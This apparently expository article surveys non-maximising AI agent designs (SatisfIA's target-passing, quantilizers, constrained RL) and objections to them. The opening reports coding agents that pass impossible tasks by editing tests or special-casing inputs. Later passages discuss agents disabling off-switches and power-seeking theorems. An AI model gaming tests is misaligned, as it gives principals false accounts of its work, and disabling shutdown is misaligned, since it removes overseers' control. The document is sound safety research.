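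GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from real software projects and the researchers had altered a single expected value in the tests. It passed 2.9% when the tasks were short programming problems and it had strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognises the tested input and returns the output needed to pass.

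In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested current models on the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, always by special-casing. The set-up differed from the earlier one, so the two sets of rates don't show a trend.

Neither method lowers the aspiration level. The agent still aims to pass every test, but it has made a pass meaningless, like the letting agent who counts the balcony as floor space. As with a lowered level, the principal receives work that falls short of what she asked for, but the shortfall is harder to detect. She can detect a lowered level by comparing it with the original, whereas here the record shows that the agent met the original level in full. A floor on the aspiration level doesn't help either, because the false result meets it.

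In the short tasks discussed here, at least, the agents did not behave as if repeated failure gradually lowered their standards until they cheated. Zhong and colleagues did find that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks, but extra attempts also give an agent more chances to make a cheat work. Ghosh examined the timing of 55 cases of special-casing and found that 16 came before the agent had run any test. The number of consecutive failed tests distinguished cheating runs from the others no better than chance.

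Giving agents an acceptable way to fail can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, the cheating rate on software-project tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

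## AI designs that aim for a set level instead of a maximum

An agent can get a high score by special-casing its tests, without doing the work the score is meant to measure. The harder an agent tries to maximize its score, the more likely it is to find such shortcuts. Some researchers therefore want to build agents that aim for a set level and gain nothing by exceeding it.

Suppose a letting agent's program can choose among 1,000 flats. Their sizes are spread evenly from 30 to 70 square metres, but a misprint lists one 34-square-metre flat as 340. If the program picks the largest listed flat, it always picks the misprinted one. If it picks at random among the flats listed at 50 square metres or more, it picks the misprinted one about once in 500 times.

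Small errors would not matter much. If every listing were wrong by at most 2 square metres, the flat with the largest listed size would be at most 4 square metres smaller than the flat that is actually largest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves the general result that if a measure is never wrong by more than ε, the option that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best option. But an error that looks small in tests may be much larger for the unusual options that optimisation leads to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation a measure can even start to work against what the developer wanted, and that this is plausibly the default.

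In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues that no powerful agent should optimise any objective, because nobody can specify human welfare precisely and a powerful agent that optimises a slightly wrong version of it could do enormous harm. Heitzig considers this restriction necessary for safety but not sufficient.

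### Passing a target forward

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project that designs such agents. In its basic design, which Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, presents with several co-authors, the principal asks for an expected total, such as 14 apples from a shopping trip. The agent has a model of the world that predicts how likely each consequence of an action is. It uses the model to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. It then repeats four steps:

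1. Give each action a target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average the current target.
4. See which state follows, and set the new target at the same relative position in that state's range.

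For example, an agent with a target of 11 might have an action that leads with equal chance to a poor state, where it can achieve totals from 0 to 10, or a rich state, where it can achieve totals from 10 to 30. The action's range runs from 5, the average of the two minimums, to 20, the average of the two maximums. This range contains 11, so the agent can take the action without mixing in another. Since 11 lies 40% of the way from 5 to 20, the next target lies 40% of the way up the range of whichever state follows. The next target is therefore 4 in the poor state and 18 in the rich one, which average 11.

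If the only actions had ranges of 0 to 8 and 15 to 25, neither range would include 11. The agent would give them targets of 8 and 15 and take the second with a probability of 3/7, which again averages 11. It would then have to maximize its total after the first action or minimize it after the second. Heitzig and colleagues suggest avoiding such extremes by calculating the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the highest and lowest possible totals.

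Getting the average right is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature exactly right. To counter this, the first step of the procedure keeps each action's target as close as possible to the current target.

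### A moving level that keeps the request

When the agent lands in the poor state, its target falls from 11 to 4, which looks like the adaptation in earlier sections. But under the averaging rule, a bad result would also lower the level for the next task, whereas here the next task starts from whatever the principal asks for. Within a task, the possible next targets always average out to the current one, so with an accurate model the target does not drift down as the salesperson's did.

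The design also differs from policies that subtract each reward from a target return. In the example, the agent has received nothing yet, so such a policy would still aim for 11 in both states. It could get at most 10 in the poor state and would get 11 in the rich one, for an average of 10.5. When nothing depends on chance, the two methods produce the same targets.

The SatisfIA design guarantees that the expected total equals the original target if that target is achievable and the model's probabilities are correct. The proof covers finite tasks in which no state can recur, and works backwards from the end of the task.

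The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the agent aims for either 4 or 18, which is little use to a principal who needs about 11 every time. Making the results steadier can require more extreme behaviour. Next targets of 10 and 12 would also average 11 and be much closer together, but the agent would then have to get the maximum out of the poor state.

An inaccurate model also breaks the guarantee. If the rich state really follows only 30% of the time, the average total is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 18 = 8.2 instead of 11. The agent's calculations don't reveal the error, because every new target is correct according to its model. If the model is too optimistic at every step, the target tends to fall throughout the task. This is drift, even though the principal's request never changes.

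### Target ranges and several criteria

Hitting an exact average requires a very precise policy, so the principal can ask for a range instead, such as 10 to 12. Each action then gets a target range no wider than the current one, so that any random mixture of actions still falls within the current range. If the upper end of the range is the highest achievable total, the request becomes "at least 10", as in satisficing, and the agent may pursue the maximum.

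*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several criteria. The principal describes a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. With two criteria, the achievable totals form an area instead of a range. Its exact shape can be complicated, so the agent works with a triangle inside it, with corners at the expected totals of three reference policies. From one step to the next, the agent keeps a target at the same relative position in the triangle, and it shrinks a target area that does not fit into the next triangle.

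With d criteria, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Simulations suggest that the number of attempts needed to find suitable policies is roughly proportional to d, but the researchers could not prove this.

As in Selten's theory, no weights convert one criterion into another. Unlike the ferry company, which lowered a goal when it could not meet all of them, this agent has no retreat variable. The principal settles every trade-off when she describes the acceptable set. If nothing in the set is achievable, the guarantee no longer applies, and someone has to decide what to ask for instead.

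The criteria can also be probabilities of events. A ferry company could ask for at least a 90% chance of arriving on time and at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. Months without a collision would not loosen the safety limit, because the company sets it in the request and the agent does not adjust it in response to results. The agent still uses its model to estimate the probability of a collision, and collisions are too rare for the company to check that estimate against its own record.

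### Using the remaining freedom

Usually only one policy, or a few, achieves the maximum, while many achieve a moderate target. The agent can choose among them by how safe they seem. One of the criteria that Dima and colleagues propose is the disordering potential of a state, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is calculated backwards from the end of the task:

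H(s) = ln Σ<sub>a</sub> e<sup>H(s,a)</sup>

H(s,a) is the disorder that could still follow action a, including uncertainty about the action's outcome. If each of k actions leads with certainty to a different final state, H is ln k, or 0.69 for two actions and 2.08 for eight. Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

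The researchers advise against always picking the action with the best safety score, because any list of criteria may leave something out, and minimising an incomplete score would again mean optimising a slightly wrong measure. Instead, they let the agent choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>−β × score</sup>, where a higher score means more danger. With β = 1, an agent that could enter either of the two states above would pick the one with two options 80% of the time.

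Sensible-looking criteria can also fail. Heitzig describes an agent with seven days to collect 14 apples, which can harvest or eat up to six a day. A criterion meant to keep the agent's targets near the middle of their ranges leads it to harvest 6, 6 and 2 apples and then rest. A criterion meant to keep each day's harvest moderate leads it to do nothing for four days and then harvest 2, 6 and 6. Both produce days of maximum effort because they are applied one step at a time, without accounting for what each step will require later. Disordering potential takes more of the future into account, but needs more computation.

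### Quantilizers

The computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, another design that stops short of the maximum. It starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the way people usually do a task. It ranks the actions by expected return and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The table applies this to the listings, with every flat equally likely in the base distribution.

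| Rule | Chance of picking the misprint | Average listed size | Average real size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flat listed at 50 m² or more | 0.2% | 61 m² | 60 m² |
| Top 10% | 1% | 71 m² | 68 m² |
| Top 1% | 10% | 97 m² | 66 m² |
| Largest listed flat | 100% | 340 m² | 34 m² |

The listed size keeps rising as q shrinks, while the real size first rises and then collapses, so a designer who sees only the listed sizes would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, in which lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

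A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of its base distribution (q = 0.1) is guaranteed to make no action more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the base distribution comes from people who cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. This guarantee weakens if the agent draws again at every step, since a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Drawing whole plans instead would avoid this, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the length of the task.

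The other difficulty is where to get a trusted base distribution, a question *Embedded Agency* raises. The paper also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build quantilizers when it improves itself or creates other agents. Random choice protects the principal only if harmful options are rare among those that pass.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the designer sets the threshold for a quantilising agent. The paper leaves open when such an agent could adapt the threshold itself. Raising it in response to faulty data could make a cautious agent seek out the errors. For example, if a threshold of 50 square metres moved halfway towards the best listing, a misprinted 340, it would rise to 195 and only the misprinted listing would qualify.

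### Fixed limits with a moving penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ, after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)

If the result is negative, λ becomes zero. Suppose a ferry company wants as much profit as possible with at most two near misses a month. A fast timetable earns 10 and causes five near misses, and a slow one earns 6 and causes one. With λ at zero, the program picks the fast timetable and exceeds the limit by three, so a step size of 0.1 raises λ to 0.3. Once λ passes 1, the slow timetable scores higher, because 6 − λ is then more than 10 − 5λ. The slow timetable stays one below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 each time the program uses it. In the long run, the program uses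 the fast timetable a quarter of the time, and near misses average two a month.

The program responds to shortfalls much as the averaging rule does, but it changes the penalty instead of the limit. If the limit were out of reach because every timetable had at least three near misses, an averaging rule would let the limit rise to three, perhaps without anyone noticing. With a fixed limit, λ would grow by at least 0.1 every round without end, so the designer could see that something was wrong.

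This protects only the quantity with the limit. The program still maximises profit and can still exploit errors in how the company measures profit. It can also exceed the limit while λ is adjusting, as in the first rounds above, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator if a breach could kill someone.

A related method learns policies whose average results fall inside a set of acceptable combinations, much like the sets in SatisfIA. Dima and colleagues say it appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² rounds of learning to come within ε of the set. They think their own method could need far fewer if the number of reference policies it has to try grows only in proportion to d.

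### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

Armstrong (2011) raises a well-known objection to satisficing agents in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an agent aims only for its expected utility to reach a certain level, and can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility, so the agent can easily reach the level by becoming one. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser unless its designers rule this out very carefully.

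A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a game show contestant who wants an expected 9 prizes. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she can either take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would take the 10, which raises her expectation to 9, so she can meet her level only by becoming a maximiser.

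Her problem comes from judging each offer separately, and an agent that passes its target forward would not have it. The achievable totals are 8 after a loss and 9 to 10 after a win, so the achievable expected total before the toss is 8.5 to 9. A target of 9 is at the top of that range, so the next target is 8 after a loss and 10 after a win. The agent therefore turns down the 9 prizes without rewriting itself. It behaves like a maximiser here only because the principal asked for the highest achievable expected total. If she had asked for 8.75, its target after a win would have been 9.5.

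This removes one reason to become a maximiser, but an agent with only a minimum level still has no reason to avoid building one. A target range with an upper limit does better. If the principal wants 12 to 16 apples, the agent has a reason not to build a machine that keeps harvesting until it has a million, provided its model predicts this. But the range limits only the quantities the principal names, so a machine that delivers 14 apples could still use up all the water in the district. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might cause others to maximise, but they treat a rule against this as outside the scope of their project.

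In a discussion of *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a commenter argued that maximisation is the wrong thing to worry about. Any highly competent agent whose goals conflict with people's is dangerous, the commenter said, even if it wants only a billion paperclips, because it might remove anyone who could interfere. Heitzig replied that the principal should also ask for a probability of success well below 100%. If she asks for 95% to 97%, an agent that already has a 96% chance gains nothing by disabling its off-switch to reach 99.9%, and would overshoot the request. But the request doesn't forbid disabling the switch, and the agent could do so and stay within the range by being careless elsewhere, so the safety criteria have to prevent that.

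### Why modest goals may still favour power

Another objection applies to many decision rules, including satisficing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The player can turn left and die at once, or turn right and later reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death only if death has a utility of 10, which is true in two of the six possible orders. It survives in the other four because survival gives it access to two of the three outcomes.

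A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 shows the same tendency. In the two orders where death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both worth at least 5, so it survives half the time. No order makes death more likely than survival. If survival led to 100 outcomes instead of two, the tendency would be much stronger. An agent that someone can switch off is in a similar position, because it can reach few outcomes once it is off.

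The general result applies to retargetable rules, where swapping the values of the outcomes can switch the agent's choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. For each assignment of values that favours the smaller set, at least one rearrangement, and often many, favours the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli expect this tendency towards the larger set to grow with the agent's ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, most final screens lie outside the first room, but an early learning program called DQN never found the way out, so no change of reward could make it leave. A program that explores better would leave under most choices of reward.

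"Most" here means most of the possible ways to rearrange the values, but designers don't choose goals by rearranging values at random. Keeping options open can also be harmless, as it is for Pac-Man. The theorem therefore doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to seize power, and Turner and Tadepalli say it doesn't prove that anyone will build an agent that seizes power. But it does show that the tendency remains when a threshold replaces a maximum.

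In reply to a similar argument, Heitzig said that nobody had formally shown the tendency to be as strong in non-maximising agents. The safety criteria in SatisfIA partly support this reply, because they stay the same when the task changes. One of these criteria, disordering potential, counts against states with many options, so it steers the agent away from them whenever the agent can meet its target elsewhere. If the target is so demanding that the agent can meet it only from a powerful position, the criteria cannot steer it away from that position.

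Heitzig has since tried to address power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that increases people's ability to reach their goals, whatever those are. A person who could reach any one of k goals with certainty has a power of log<sub>2</sub> k bits, so a choice between two goals counts as one bit. In the simplest version, the agent adds up −2<sup>−power</sup> over everyone. Two people with one bit each give a total of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If one of them loses that choice, their term drops to −1, and the agent cannot make up for the loss because the total stays below −1 however much power the other gains.

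Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that uses soft maximisation, in which better actions are more likely but never certain, to reduce the risks of optimising too hard. The agent has no level at which it has done enough. It relies instead on a better objective, which makes it vulnerable again to errors in that objective.

### What settling for less costs

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) doubt that satisficers and quantilizers are worth the loss in performance. They expect these designs to perform significantly worse because they limit an agent's planning in every task. They also note that most methods of limiting optimisation have not been tried in frontier systems. The exception they name trains an agent over short horizons and has an overseer approve its plans.

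How much is lost by aiming for a set level depends on the task and on how accurate the measure is. A household that needs 14 apples loses nothing if the agent stops at 14, but a laboratory looking for the most effective drug has no obvious stopping point. In the listings without a misprint, picking at random among flats of at least 50 square metres gives an average of 60 when 70 was available. With the misprint, the same rule beats the maximiser by 26 square metres. Limits on optimisation are therefore most useful where designers have reason to distrust the measure, and applying them to every task wastes much of their value.

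Meeting a level can also take less computing than finding a maximum. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) studies two-player games in which costs build up over time. A discount factor sets how quickly later costs lose weight. When it is a whole number, checking whether a player can meet a threshold takes time proportional to the size of the game. The best known methods for finding the optimum can take much longer, though the time saved does not make up for a worse result.

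SatisfIA is also hard to apply to current AI systems. Its designers want to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world, so that they can prove things about the rule. A language model learns its knowledge and its way of deciding together in one network. Developers could use a separate program to choose among actions that a language model proposes, as Bartleby-1.2 does, but any guarantee would then depend on how accurately the language model predicts the consequences of those actions.

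Experiments have done little to settle the dispute. Dima and colleagues' simulations measure how much work it takes to find reference policies, not whether the agent avoids harm. In 2026, Shinriki and colleagues compared satisficing rules with Thompson sampling, a strong method for maximising reward, but they scored every method by its regret on bandit problems with accurate rewards. Such a test can't show whether maximising does harm when the rewards are inaccurate. To test the case for set levels, researchers would have to give both satisficing and maximising agents a measure with hidden errors and score them on what the principal wanted.
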